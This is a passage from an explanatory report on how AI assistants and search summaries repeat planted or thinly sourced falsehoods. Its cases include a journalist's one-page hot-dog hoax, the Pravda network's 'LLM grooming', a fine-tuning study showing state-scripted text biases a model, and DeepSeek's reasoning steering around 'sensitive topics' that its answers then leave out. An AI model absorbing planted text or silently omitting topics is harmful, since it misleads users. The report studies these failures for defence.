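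An instruction to use only each source's earliest report helped Haiku when the other reports were copies, but made its answers worse when they were independent. With independent reports, the two strongest models also did worse because they followed the instruction almost perfectly, which moved their answers about 21 percentage points (root mean square) away from the correct probability. An answer engine that always counts each publisher only once would make the same mistake if a newspaper sent two reporters to investigate separately.

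None of these experiments tested a leading model with live search on a question where an official record conflicts with many copied pages, so the size of the effect there is unknown. Bara (2026) argues in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* that no method that uses only the reports can generally distinguish copying from independent confirmation, because either could have produced the same reports. In Bara's tests, a method that treated every report as independent gave ranges that contained the true value 94% of the time with one report, but only 26% of the time with 32 reports drawn from the same evidence.

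Software can remove some copied reports before a model reads them. In a simulated stream of news, Metales and colleagues linked copied reports into groups and showed the models only the earliest from each group. As a result, the share of copied lies that the four models accepted fell by 10 to 24 percentage points, while the share of truths they accepted fell by at most 4.2 points on average.

Comparing wording completely failed to detect copies that a language model had rewritten. Comparing names, dates and figures worked much better and caught 91% of the rewrites by phi4. But it caught only 17% of the reports that journalists had based on a shared source, because journalists usually add details of their own.

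## False answers from planted stories and thinly covered topics

A reporter, companies selling products and a large pro-Kremlin network have all got false claims into the answers of deployed AI assistants. The reporter did this with a single page on a personal website, while the network published millions of pages.

A coordinated falsehood is a false claim that one actor or network places on many pages so that it looks widely confirmed. For example, someone wanting to harm a drug company could set up fifty health websites reporting a recall that never happened. A data void is a topic with few reliable pages, so whatever someone publishes first fills the search results. The term comes from Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft's Bing and the researcher danah boyd. In Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids* (2024), boyd recalls that in 2016 they watched people take over search results for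 terms that few others used.

An assistant can expose a coordinated falsehood by tracing the pages that repeat it to their common origin. In a data void, where little has been published on a topic, the assistant may find only one page and have nothing to compare it with.

### Jokes that reached Google's summaries

Soon after Google introduced AI Overviews in May 2024, someone who asked why the cheese slid off their home-made pizza got advice to add glue. Someone else asked how many rocks to eat and read that geologists at the University of California, Berkeley, recommend at least one small rock a day. Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, recalls both answers in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. The glue advice came from a Reddit user's joke, posted about eleven years earlier, and the rock advice came from The Onion, a satirical newspaper.

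Google responded by limiting satire and users' posts in its overviews. *New sources of inaccuracy* recounts that in February 2025 an overview still presented as fact an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers.

A preference for primary sources wouldn't have prevented the glue answer, because the Reddit comment was the original record of the joke and no official body publishes guidance on keeping cheese on a pizza. A preference for competent sources, such as a tested recipe, would have worked. The answer about rocks attributed its advice to Berkeley, so an assistant could have searched Berkeley's own website and found no such advice.

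### One page about a hot-dog contest

In February 2026, Germain tested a tip that anyone could change what assistants tell people by publishing a blog post. He spent about 20 minutes writing a page for his personal website that ranked technology journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat. He put himself first, with 7.5 hot dogs at the 2026 South Dakota Hot Dog International, a contest that doesn't exist.

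Within 24 hours, people who asked Google or ChatGPT about the subject got Germain's ranking. According to Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything*, the Gemini app and AI Overviews copied his text almost word for word. Anthropic's Claude didn't repeat the claim, either because it screened sources better or because it was slower to find the page.

The assistants had no web consensus to follow. Hardly anyone had searched for the topic, so one page filled the results. That page was also a first-hand account by the supposed winner, so a crude preference for primary sources would have favoured it. It would have been more useful to look for records that the winner didn't write, such as an organiser's results or a local news report. A lack of such records is only weak evidence that a very small contest didn't happen. But the author had ranked himself first, so an assistant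 had good reason to say that the claim came from one man's website.

Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, then tried to take the title with a hoax article about a later contest in Paris, but the assistant still named Germain as champion. Germain suspects that his BBC article and several blog posts had strengthened his page, even though the BBC article said his contest was invented. If he is right, debunking a false claim can help it by adding to the pages that mention it, but one failed hoax is weak evidence for this.

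Gizmodo later found that Google's overview no longer named a champion. ChatGPT first listed hypothetical winners, but when the reporter asked for real information, it traced the story to a single misleading or humorous source and linked to Germain's post. Both systems could give a sound answer once other people had written about the hoax. Germain had also invented a ranking of traffic police who are good at hula-hooping. When his Scientific American interviewer searched for that ranking, the overview described a Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland who directs traffic with hoops.

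Companies use the same trick to sell things. Germain cites a study of searches for the best product of some kind. In about 44% of cases, ChatGPT cited a company's blog post that ranked the company first. Gizmodo's examples from his reporting include a brand of cannabis gummies that got an AI tool to describe its products as free from side effects. Searches for the best hair transplant clinics in Turkey returned claims from the clinics' press releases. A company's website is the original record of what it says about its products, so preferring primary sources would make these answers worse. For side effects, an assistant needs a source that is competent to judge them and has no product to sell, such as a drug regulator.

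### The Pravda network

The best-known coordinated falsehoods on the web come from the Pravda network, which is unrelated to the Soviet newspaper. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes the network as about 150 websites that copy Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers and do no reporting of their own. The Decoder reports that Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, traces the network to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

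The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, warned in February 2025 that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots more than human readers. Researchers call this LLM grooming, which means planting text online in the hope that it will enter a language model's training data or search results. John Mark Dougan, an American in Moscow whom NewsGuard links to Russian campaigns, told a meeting there in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

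NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, tested ten chatbots in March 2025 on 15 false stories from the network. infoDOCKET's *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the chatbots repeated the false story in 33.55% of answers, debunked it in 48.22% and gave no real response in 18.22%. NewsGuard asked about each story in three ways, which it calls innocent, leading and malign. The malign requests imitate someone who wants to spread the story, so the combined rate of 33.55% probably overstates how often an ordinary user would see a false story repeated.

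One of the network's stories was about a Danish pilot. After Russia attacked the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih on 17 January 2025, Russian state media claimed that the strike had killed Jepp Hansen, a Dane who was training Ukrainians to fly F-16s. In *AI and Data Voids*, Sadeghi (2025), who covers foreign influence for NewsGuard, reports that chatbots from You.com and Meta repeated this as fact. Denmark's Defence Command told NewsGuard that it had no F-16 instructor of that name.

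A search for an announcement from the Defence Command would probably have prevented the false answer. Denmark would normally announce such a death, and a chatbot that found no announcement could have told the user so. It shouldn't have concluded much more than that on the first day, because an army may have reasons to hide a loss.

In a later test, NewsGuard asked leading chatbots whether the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, had staged drone incidents at airports to build support for military spending. Several answered that he had and cited Pravda articles, according to NewsGuard's *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian 'Infection'* (2025). Official records are less useful here, since a government that had staged the incidents wouldn't publish a record of it. Tracing the articles would still help, because they all lead back to sources with an interest in the story and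 no evidence for it.

By December 2025 the network had more than 200 sites and published an estimated 3.6 million articles a year. NewsGuard's co-chief executive, Steven Brill, put the average at about 18,000 articles for each of 207 false claims. That is roughly the yearly total divided by 207, which suggests that the average counts every article as support for one of the claims. The network also copies a lot of other material, so the true average is probably lower. Even 1,000 copies of a claim would outnumber a single official denial while adding almost no evidence.

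### Planted stories or missing information?

Researchers disagree about why chatbots repeat such claims. NewsGuard blames deliberately planted stories, while *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) blames a shortage of reliable pages.

On 22 April 2025, researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. Five questions came from NewsGuard's report. Three were about widely debunked claims, such as the claim that NATO forces fight in Ukraine. The other five closely matched obscure Pravda stories, such as one about 13 Pentagon-supervised biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. They asked each chatbot every question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, for 416 answers in total.

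Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. The researchers reasoned that if grooming had worked, Pravda links would appear in answers to all kinds of questions, but none appeared for the widely debunked claims. NewsGuard's questions accounted for 14 of the links and the obscure questions for 20, so the chatbots seem to have cited the network when they could find little else. Alyukov and colleagues also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions and for mixing answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation.

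These results explain the citations better than they explain the false answers. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, yet it never cited a Pravda site. Copilot produced 28 of the 34 answers with Pravda links but was no more likely than ChatGPT to support a false claim. Gemini may have used other pages, or it may have learned the claims in training, as people who warn about grooming fear. It isn't possible to tell which from this study. The study was also small, and all four models are now old.

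An answer can cite a propaganda site without endorsing its claims. Only four of the 34 answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. But about a third of the rest presented Pravda sites as one side of "conflicting reports", and only one explicitly identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation. AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, found state-aligned propaganda in 57% of answers about global conflicts, but some of those answers may have cited a Russian outlet only to report the Russian government's claims.

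A false answer can also result from both a planted story and thin coverage. An invented event, such as the death of a pilot who never existed, starts out as a data void because no one has written about it. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that the Pravda network targets such gaps, since it mass-translates pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media cover the subject. But a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many gaps even if it doesn't target them.

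Sadeghi, who argues that false stories are planted deliberately, also describes chatbots failing on thinly covered topics. Chatbots answered well about the Bucha massacre, which journalists had covered in many languages, but badly about obscure claims that Ukrainian officials had bought villas and yachts with Western aid. Tests by the Times of London and a Nordic research centre found that chatbots were especially likely to cite Pravda articles in Gaelic, Finnish, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian, which have fewer reliable pages than English.

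NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* describes a working paper by Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich. Wack found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

Blocking Pravda sites would solve the problem only if those sites were its sole cause. By May 2025 some chatbots had stopped citing the network, but Sadeghi reports that they still repeated the same stories and cited other propaganda sites. The stories can also reach sources that an assistant has good reason to trust. Wikipedia articles have quoted Pravda sites, according to EUvsDisinfo, an EU project that tracks Russian disinformation. Developers can also filter training data, and *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes doing this for Pravda and other sites under EU sanctions.

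Adding reliable pages seems to help. *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* tested four leading models on 63 fabrications from eight influence operations. Of the 2,268 answers, 81% rejected the fabrication, 3% repeated it, and 16% left the matter unclear. Models rejected a story 93% of the time when at least one IFCN-certified fact-checking organisation had debunked it, compared with 76% for other stories. Fact-checkers may choose stories that are easier to disprove, which could explain part of the gap.

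The models also tended to reuse the wording of published corrections that had appeared in time for their training, which suggests that the fact-checks worked partly through training data. If one published correction can influence a model this way, planted articles might too, so it would be unwise to dismiss grooming just because chatbots rarely cite the planted pages.

### State propaganda in 2026

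NPR and NewsGuard tested newer assistants in mid-July 2026. They chose 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or actors aligned with them had spread since December 2025. For each story, they wrote a neutral question, such as whether the event happened, and a leading question that assumed it did. NewsGuard put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access, and NPR judged the answers against NewsGuard's fact-checks.

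An answer counted as debunking a claim only if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed the claim or its sources correctly at some point, and reached the right conclusion. The chatbots met this standard about three-quarters of the time. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine. When asked why Ukraine had bombed it, all six chatbots and Google's AI Overview rejected the premise.

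The summaries at the top of search results did worse. Overall, they debunked most of the stories, but Bing's failed to do so more than half the time. Google's did better, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions and Google for all but three, so the two were compared on different sets of questions.

NPR also compared AI answers with ordinary search results. In this comparison, it counted an AI answer as a failure only if it didn't challenge the false story at all, and a page of links only if every relevant link repeated the story uncritically. By this measure, chatbots failed less often than pages of links, and summaries failed more often. Both standards were lenient. A page with one accurate link below several false ones would pass, although a hurried reader might never reach the accurate one.

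In one false story, thousands of Ukrainian soldiers received medical treatment in France and then stayed there illegally. Meta AI attributed the story to a 2025 report in the French magazine Le Point, but the magazine had published no such report. The claim came from a video that imitated its branding. Meta AI's answer included a caveat that it couldn't find official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph and again at the end. Searching the primary source, Le Point's website, would have shown that the report was missing, whereas a general preference for respected publishers could have made the fake more convincing.

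Another story exaggerated support for a petition to remove Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te. ChatGPT noted that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, and that nobody had publicly audited them. In a separate NewsGuard test in Mandarin, DeepSeek repeated the claim that more than a third of the population had signed, and cited the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Copilot cited AmigoNews, part of a network of 13 fake news sites that French officials had identified. The petition's counter would be the primary source, but one person may be able to sign an online petition many times. ChatGPT's answer was better than simply repeating that count, because it included the figure's apparent source and the lack of a public audit.

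Source quality may also have affected Claude. State-aligned sources appeared more often in its answers when it failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded. This is only a correlation, and the harder stories may have had fewer good sources. Anthropic told NPR that Claude is designed to point out when claims are disputed or sources may have a particular viewpoint.

Google objected that the questions were rare and didn't represent normal use, and that many answers counted as failures gave useful context and links. The objection is partly fair, because a test of six chatbots on 30 questions about known propaganda can't measure how often people encounter it. But few people ask about any one obscure story, so rare questions are where planted pages are likely to succeed.

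### NewsGuard's regular audits and its products

NewsGuard's own audits report higher failure rates. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% a year later. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) points to two changes during that year, as companies made chatbots decline fewer questions and gave them access to the web. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims in January 2026 and found a rate of more than 28%. NewsGuard repeated the audit with the same chatbots in May.

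The failure rate in another audit depends heavily on counting refusals as failures. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones, mainly because the Chinese chatbots often refused to answer. A refusal leaves the user uninformed but doesn't spread the false claim.

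NewsGuard has a commercial interest in these numbers because it licenses its ratings of 35,000 publishers and its database of debunked claims to technology companies, and a high error rate makes both easier to sell. In December 2025 it announced that ten leading chatbots had repeated Russian claims in 20% of answers to 30 prompts, while a model with NewsGuard's data had repeated none. But that data included debunks of false claims NewsGuard already tracked, and the system gave the model the relevant debunk whenever a prompt matched. The test therefore shows that a model can use a correction it is given, but provides little evidence about claims that nobody has checked yet.

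The regular audits are still a reasonable sign that the problem persists. In the joint test with NPR, which used NewsGuard's stories and fact-checks, NPR's journalists did the scoring, and the chatbots still failed to debunk the stories about a quarter of the time. But the regular audits are a poor estimate of how often an ordinary user gets a false answer.

### Claims that nobody has checked yet

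Breaking news often creates a temporary data void, because false posts appear before anyone has had time to check them. In February 2026 Full Fact began asking ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models about claims just before it published its articles on them, and again afterwards. In August it reported 39 major errors from the first five months. It didn't say how many questions it had asked, so the error rate is unknown.

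Most of the errors involved images and video. ChatGPT, Grok and two Gemini models accepted an AI-generated picture of Earth as a real photograph from the Artemis II moon mission. NASA, which ran the mission, publishes its photographs, so searching its collection would have been a good check. Grok mistook footage of a fire in Glasgow for the result of an Iranian strike on Tel Aviv. No official collection covers every fire, so an assistant would have had to find the original video and work out where it was filmed, as Urbani advises journalists to do.

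Gemini 2.5 Flash claimed that City of York Council had published statements about the distress that flag displays had caused. The council's own website could have settled whether it had. Grok made a different mistake, citing a genuine lease decision notice from Manchester City Council as evidence that preparations for what became Number 10 North were under way before Andy Burnham's election as an MP. The notice had nothing to do with those preparations. Preferring primary sources would not have prevented this error and might have encouraged it.

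Misread records can also mislead a large audience. During the war between Israel and Iran in 2025, people used data from the flight-tracking site Flightradar24 to claim that a Chinese military cargo plane had secretly flown into Iran. NewsGuard found that chatbots repeated this more than any other false claim in its audit. The tracking data was an original record, but the claim was an interpretation of it. An assistant needed an aviation expert or the airline to explain the data.

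Full Fact's articles often supplied the missing information. All the models that had treated a fake picture of a Ryanair cabin window as real gave correct answers after the fact-check appeared. Two Gemini models still treated the fake picture of Earth as real, and Grok's answer corrected a false quotation attributed to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but wrongly stated that he wasn't the mayor. Full Fact is a secondary source that had examined the original material, and such a source is more useful to an assistant than the original image alone.

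OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used its programming interface, which differs from the ChatGPT most people use, and had supplied links to social media posts instead of the image or video files. Relying on links is a serious limitation, because a model that can't open a post may have to guess what it shows. Google said the Gemini models were out of date and that its website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. But Google ran those tests after Full Fact contacted it, when fact-checks were already online. Several errors also came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was part of Google's newest generation at the time of the trial.

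### Searches that assume a conspiracy

The wording of a question can lead an assistant to misleading pages even when reliable ones exist. *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* (Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam, 2026) compares Google's first page of results, collected for a week in January 2026, for neutral searches and for searches that suggested belief in one of two conspiracy theories. One theory holds that aircraft trails are part of a secret programme to change the weather or climate. The other holds that 15-minute cities, an urban plan that puts daily needs close to home, are a plot to monitor and control residents.

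The overviews generally rejected both theories, though often with little more than the word "misinformation". However, 12.5% of overviews about 15-minute cities presented false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. When the researchers searched for "15 minute cities versus smart cities control", the overview described critics as focusing on the control aspect, "blurring the lines between convenience and surveillance". Deciding what belongs in the 12.5% takes some judgement, because people have reasonable concerns about surveillance technology in cities. But a claim that a council plans to confine residents to their neighbourhoods can be checked against the council's published plan.

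Overviews handled the older theory about aircraft trails better. After researchers criticised its results on that subject in 2015, Google moved the worst ones down. Ordinary links weren't reliable either, since the conspiratorial searches also returned YouTube videos and Facebook posts promoting the theories. One overview used a source that linked to a prominent conspiracy theorist's book on Amazon.

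Google replied that its overviews, like traditional search, are meant to match web content to the words in a query, and that the vast majority are accurate. Matching words is part of the problem, because a council's transport plan, the primary source on what the council intends to do, probably doesn't contain the word "segregation", while a video attacking the plan may repeat it many times. If someone searches for "15 minute city segregation", the assistant needs to run another search for the council's plan, because a preference for primary sources can't help if retrieval never finds one.

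## Errors, capture and gatekeeping by official sources

An assistant that favours official sources will resist most planted stories, but it will also repeat whatever those sources get wrong. Some false statements are honest errors, as when a health agency misjudges thin evidence. Others result from capture, when an institution's publications are controlled by an interest it should be independent of. An agency will probably correct an honest error, but a captured agency may compound its false statements. Gatekeeping can do harm even when official sources are honest, because whoever chooses which sources an assistant may trust can keep other people from being heard.

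### The WHO's error about airborne COVID-19

On 28 March 2020, the World Health Organization (WHO) posted on social media: "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne." It said that the virus spread mainly through droplets from coughs, sneezes and speech, and that these droplets were too heavy to hang in the air. It advised people to stay a metre apart, disinfect surfaces and wash their hands.

This was wrong, because infected people also breathe out much smaller particles, called aerosols, which can float for hours and build up in a badly ventilated room. The WHO took almost 21 months to correct the statement fully.

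| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2020 | The WHO states as a fact that COVID-19 is not airborne |
| July 2020 | An appeal backed by 239 scientists asks health bodies to recognise airborne spread, and the WHO replies that it can't rule this out in crowded, badly ventilated rooms |
| April 2021 | The WHO's public guidance accepts that aerosols can infect people more than a metre away |
| December 2021 | The guidance uses the word "airborne" |

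The word "airborne" caused part of the delay. Hospital staff used it for diseases such as measles, which spread over long distances and require special masks and isolation rooms, so the WHO's advisers wanted strong evidence before applying it to a new virus. Most of the public would have understood "not airborne" to mean they couldn't catch the virus through the air from across a room. Soumya Swaminathan, then the WHO's chief scientist, said in 2022 that the organisation should have acknowledged airborne spread much earlier.

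Following the web consensus in April 2020 wouldn't have helped, because many newspapers, employers and health departments were repeating the WHO. Asking who was competent to judge the claim would have been more useful. How long a small particle stays in the air is a question of physics, and aerosol scientists can answer it better than specialists in hospital hygiene. By July 2020, an assistant could have given the WHO's position with its date and added that 239 scientists disputed it. In March that would have been much harder, since few of the objections were public yet.

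Official bodies can also pass errors to one another. *DeepSeek for healthcare*, an article on the risks of using the Chinese model DeepSeek in medicine, recounts that early in the COVID-19 outbreak, Chinese authorities reported no clear evidence that the virus spread between people, while restricting doctors from sharing evidence that it did. International health organisations then amplified the Chinese statements. An assistant might have counted the Chinese government and an international agency as two authorities in agreement, although the agency was relying on the government.

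Defenders of institutions can point out that the WHO's error about airborne transmission was traceable. The WHO had published a dated statement under its own name, so critics knew whom to challenge and everyone could see when the advice changed. Nobody had a comparable duty to correct the false claim about who invented the toaster, which stayed on Wikipedia for ten years. But the WHO's error stood for 21 months, a long time in a pandemic, and traceability doesn't help people who act on an error before it is corrected.

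Such errors are probably also rarer in official advice than on the web as a whole, though one case isn't enough to tell. People remember the WHO's mistake about aerosols partly because it was unusual. In the same weeks, websites were claiming that 5G phone masts caused the disease, which the WHO rightly rejected. An assistant that stopped trusting the WHO over that mistake would have had a worse guide to most other questions about the virus.

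### What capture means

The term "regulatory capture" comes from the study of regulation. In a 2006 review, the economist Ernesto Dal Bó distinguishes two meanings. In the narrow sense, a regulated monopoly manipulates the agency that should control it, as when an electricity company persuades its regulator to allow excessive prices. In the broad sense, special interests influence any kind of state action, including taxes and monetary policy.

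Capture matters to an assistant when it affects what the agency publishes. A regulator that sets prices to suit an electricity company may still keep an accurate record of those prices. Its price list would still be authoritative, but its report on whether the prices are fair would deserve little trust.

### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used to say on its website that there is "no link between receiving vaccines and developing autism spectrum disorder", as quoted in CIDRAP News' *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy*. On 19 November 2025, the agency changed this to say that "'vaccines do not cause autism' is not an evidence-based claim". It reasoned that studies "have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism".

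The page contradicted its old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", which stayed in place with an asterisk. According to a footnote, the heading remained because of an agreement with Senator Bill Cassidy, a doctor who chairs the Senate's health committee.

The new wording sets a standard that no research can meet. Studies can show that any effect must be very small, but they can't prove that there is none. By that standard, the CDC couldn't say that vaccines don't cause a condition, whatever the condition was. Several infant vaccines contain aluminium, and a Danish study of about 1.2 million children, published in July 2025, found that those who had received more of it by the age of two were no more likely to develop autism. That is good evidence against a link, though it can't rule out a tiny one.

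The health department told the Los Angeles Times (2025) that health authorities had ignored studies supporting a link, and that the update reflected "gold standard, evidence-based science". Sean O'Leary, who chairs the American Academy of Pediatrics' committee on infectious disease, told the newspaper he didn't know whether people could still trust the CDC. A week later, national autism and disability organisations called the new claim false in a joint statement. AUCD's *Leading Autism and Disability Organizations Statement on CDC’s Vaccines and Autism Page* (2025) cites nearly three decades of research, including dozens of high-quality studies of millions of people. A WHO committee on vaccine safety reviewed the evidence in December and again found no causal link.

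Whether this counts as capture depends on what the CDC should be independent of. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. heads the department that includes the CDC, and he founded the anti-vaccine group Children's Health Defense. Disability Scoop's *CDC Revises Autism-Vaccine Stance, Alarming Experts* (2025) reports that activists at the group welcomed the change. The autism scientist Helen Tager-Flusberg told KFF Health News that Kennedy had given the CDC's review of vaccine safety to longtime anti-vaccine campaigners, and accused them of "massaging the data". The administration had also fired the CDC's director, Susan Monarez, less than a month after the Senate confirmed her. *Senator backs Trump CDC pick Schwartz, boosting path to confirmation* (Aboulenein, 2026) reports that she had clashed with Kennedy over vaccine policy.

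An elected government may reasonably direct its agencies on policy, such as which vaccines the state should pay for, but an election can't settle whether vaccines cause autism. On that question, the CDC should be independent of what its minister believed before taking office. The change therefore seems to be capture in Dal Bó's broad sense, although no regulated company took control. It also came before any new evidence. Seitz and Armour (2026) report in *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes* that Kennedy's own research had still found nothing to link vaccines and autism by August 2026.

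In July 2026, the CDC replaced the footnote about Cassidy with a note that scientists haven't identified the root causes of autism, and left the rest of the page unchanged. According to Disability Scoop's *CDC Faces Renewed Criticism Over Stance On Autism, Vaccines* (2026), Cassidy called the edit a "sign of good faith" intended to win his support for Erica Schwartz, the president's nominee to lead the agency. If so, officials changed a public health page as part of a negotiation over an appointment. That would be stronger evidence of capture than a scientific claim most experts reject, since an agency can make such a claim honestly.

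The page is still the best source on the CDC's position, but a poor one on whether vaccines cause autism. For that, an assistant needs systematic reviews and the conclusions of health bodies in several countries. An assistant that trusted everything on the CDC's website equally would have changed its answer overnight, although the evidence had not changed. A reversal that cites no important new study is a warning sign, and software could detect it by comparing the page with an archived copy.

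Distrusting the whole website would be a mistake too. When the CDC changed this page, other pages on its site and on the Food and Drug Administration's still stated that studies show no link. The CDC's case counts also remain useful to anyone asking about the 2026 measles resurgence, the worst in the United States in three decades. An assistant should lower its trust most on subjects where the agency's leaders have a known stake in the answer, such as vaccine safety, and much less on subjects like how to store cooked rice.

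Other institutions can take over some of a captured agency's role. *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump’s CDC on Vaccine Guidance* (Brown, 2026) reports that many paediatricians felt they could no longer direct families to the CDC, so some began to write their own guidance. An assistant with a fixed list of trusted websites from 2024 would miss this shift. The list's editors have to revise it, and they should be able to justify each change with evidence about the source's statements, because a list that follows their political preferences would have the same fault as the CDC's page.

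### How a state can shape the consensus

Parents who doubted the CDC's new page could easily find doctors and newspapers that contradicted it. But in a country where the government controls most of the media, the official source and the web consensus may both repeat the government's version. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six studies of how such control affects AI models, mostly using China as an example.

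The researchers first looked for state-coordinated text in CulturaX, a large public collection of web pages for training language models, by comparing five-word sequences with two collections of Chinese articles. According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *State media control generates regime-friendly chatbot responses*, these contained 530,694 newspaper articles based on government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, a study app linked to the Communist Party. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX, a rate about 41 times that of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%.

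UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say by Shaping the Web* reports that only about 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news websites. The rest spread through apps, reposts and ordinary web pages. An answer engine that only labelled government websites as state media would miss most of this material. It would have to compare the text itself to find that an apparently independent page repeats a script.

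The second study tested whether commercial models had memorised material from state-coordinated media. Given the first half of a distinctive phrase from these media, the models completed it correctly 3% to 10% of the time, which matched or exceeded their rate for general web text. This suggests they had probably seen such phrases often, although stock political phrases may also be easy to guess. Messing, one of the researchers, later tested newer models and found substantially higher rates.

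In the third study, Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes what a model writes. They further trained Llama-2-13b, a small model from 2023, on state-coordinated articles. After as few as 6,400 documents, nearly 80% of its answers to questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Scripted articles had more effect than other Chinese news articles, and much more than general Chinese text. The effect also appeared in other languages, most strongly in those with writing systems similar to Chinese.

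This is good evidence that state-coordinated text can make a model more favourable to a government, but it doesn't mean that a government could sway a leading assistant by publishing 6,400 articles. The researchers added their documents after the model's original training, while a commercial developer mixes such text with trillions of other words and then trains the model further on how to answer.

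In the fourth and fifth studies, researchers asked commercial models the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine people compared the answers without knowing which language each had come from, and judged the Chinese one more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons. For questions that had nothing to do with China, the rate was no different from chance, so the models weren't simply more positive in Chinese. The researchers found the same pattern with questions that real users had asked chatbots, and with questions about Russia and North Korea in those countries' languages.

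A final comparison covered 37 countries whose national language is spoken mainly there. Models were more favourable to governments with tight media control when answering in the country's own language than in English. For countries with a free press, answers in the two languages differed little, and those in the local language were sometimes slightly more critical.

The comparison between countries is only a correlation. Censorship could produce the same pattern without any scripted articles, by removing criticism from the web. Some people may also write favourably about their government because they approve of it. The training experiment shows that scripted text is one plausible cause, but can't show how much of the difference in commercial models it explains. Margaret Roberts, one of the researchers, told UC San Diego that the results aren't evidence that AI companies set out to please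 these governments, or that the governments had chatbots in mind.

Developers' own rules can also affect answers. *Do language models favor their home countries?* reports how four models, including DeepSeek, rated world leaders on a five-point scale. DeepSeek rated China's president, Xi Jinping, more favourably in Chinese than in English, which is consistent with an effect of its training text. But the paper also reports that DeepSeek's written reasoning about Xi often mentioned avoiding "sensitive topics" such as Taiwan, which its answers then left out. This avoidance looks more like the result of an instruction or a habit from later training.

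### State media in the pages an assistant retrieves

Similar problems can arise when a model searches. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, gathered 118 million state media articles from existing web collections. They asked four older models, including GPT-4o, 720 questions about who owns 251 disputed territories, and supplied articles retrieved from the claimants' state media. When a question in one country's language retrieved only that country's media, the answers shifted towards its claims. The effect was strongest with English-language articles, which governments often write for foreign readers.

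When the models instead received articles from all the claimants, their answers became more consistent across languages but agreed less with Wikipedia, which served as the answer key. Retrieving state media lowered agreement with Wikipedia in 8 of 16 settings and raised it in 2. Retrieving Wikipedia raised agreement in 7 of 8 settings, which is unsurprising because those models could read the source of the answer key. The models also had to name one owner, whereas an assistant can explain that two countries claim the same land.

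Official sources can't settle a dispute between governments, and a count of pages favours the government that publishes more. A case study on Russia and Ukraine used 215,984 English articles from controlled Russian outlets and 4,066 from controlled Ukrainian ones, a ratio of about 53 to 1. Some Russian articles stated that Crimea "rejoined" Russia, while Ukrainian ones stated that Russia "annexed" it. An assistant that counted these articles would mostly measure the size of the two countries' media operations.

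Even independent journalists may depend on state media for material. *Exposing the obscured influence of state-controlled media via causal inference* estimates how often one outlet uses a quotation because another did. When a Russian outlet used a quotation after state-controlled media had, the state-controlled media's use of it was the estimated cause in 24.2% of cases on average. The figure was 24.7% for Echo of Moscow, a radio station known for its independence until the government shut it down in 2022. This doesn't show that the station shared the state's views, since a journalist may repeat an official's words to criticise them. But two outlets that rely on the same official's account of an event are not independent sources on it.

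Barnett's test is whether someone could have predicted the agreement. A newspaper's agreement with the government therefore adds some evidence if the paper could safely have contradicted it, but none if the paper must print the government's script. An assistant should give more weight to whether a source was free to disagree than to whether the state pays for it.

State funding alone is a poor sign of capture. State Media Monitor, a database that Li and colleagues used, classes public broadcasters in Britain, Canada and Australia as editorially independent. State media supply more than 6% of the collection's pages in Māori and in Scottish Gaelic, all from independent broadcasters. But the classifications can change. In 2025 the database moved the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America, from independent to controlled. An assistant using such a label needs to check that it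 applied when the article appeared.

### Who is missing from a list of trusted sources

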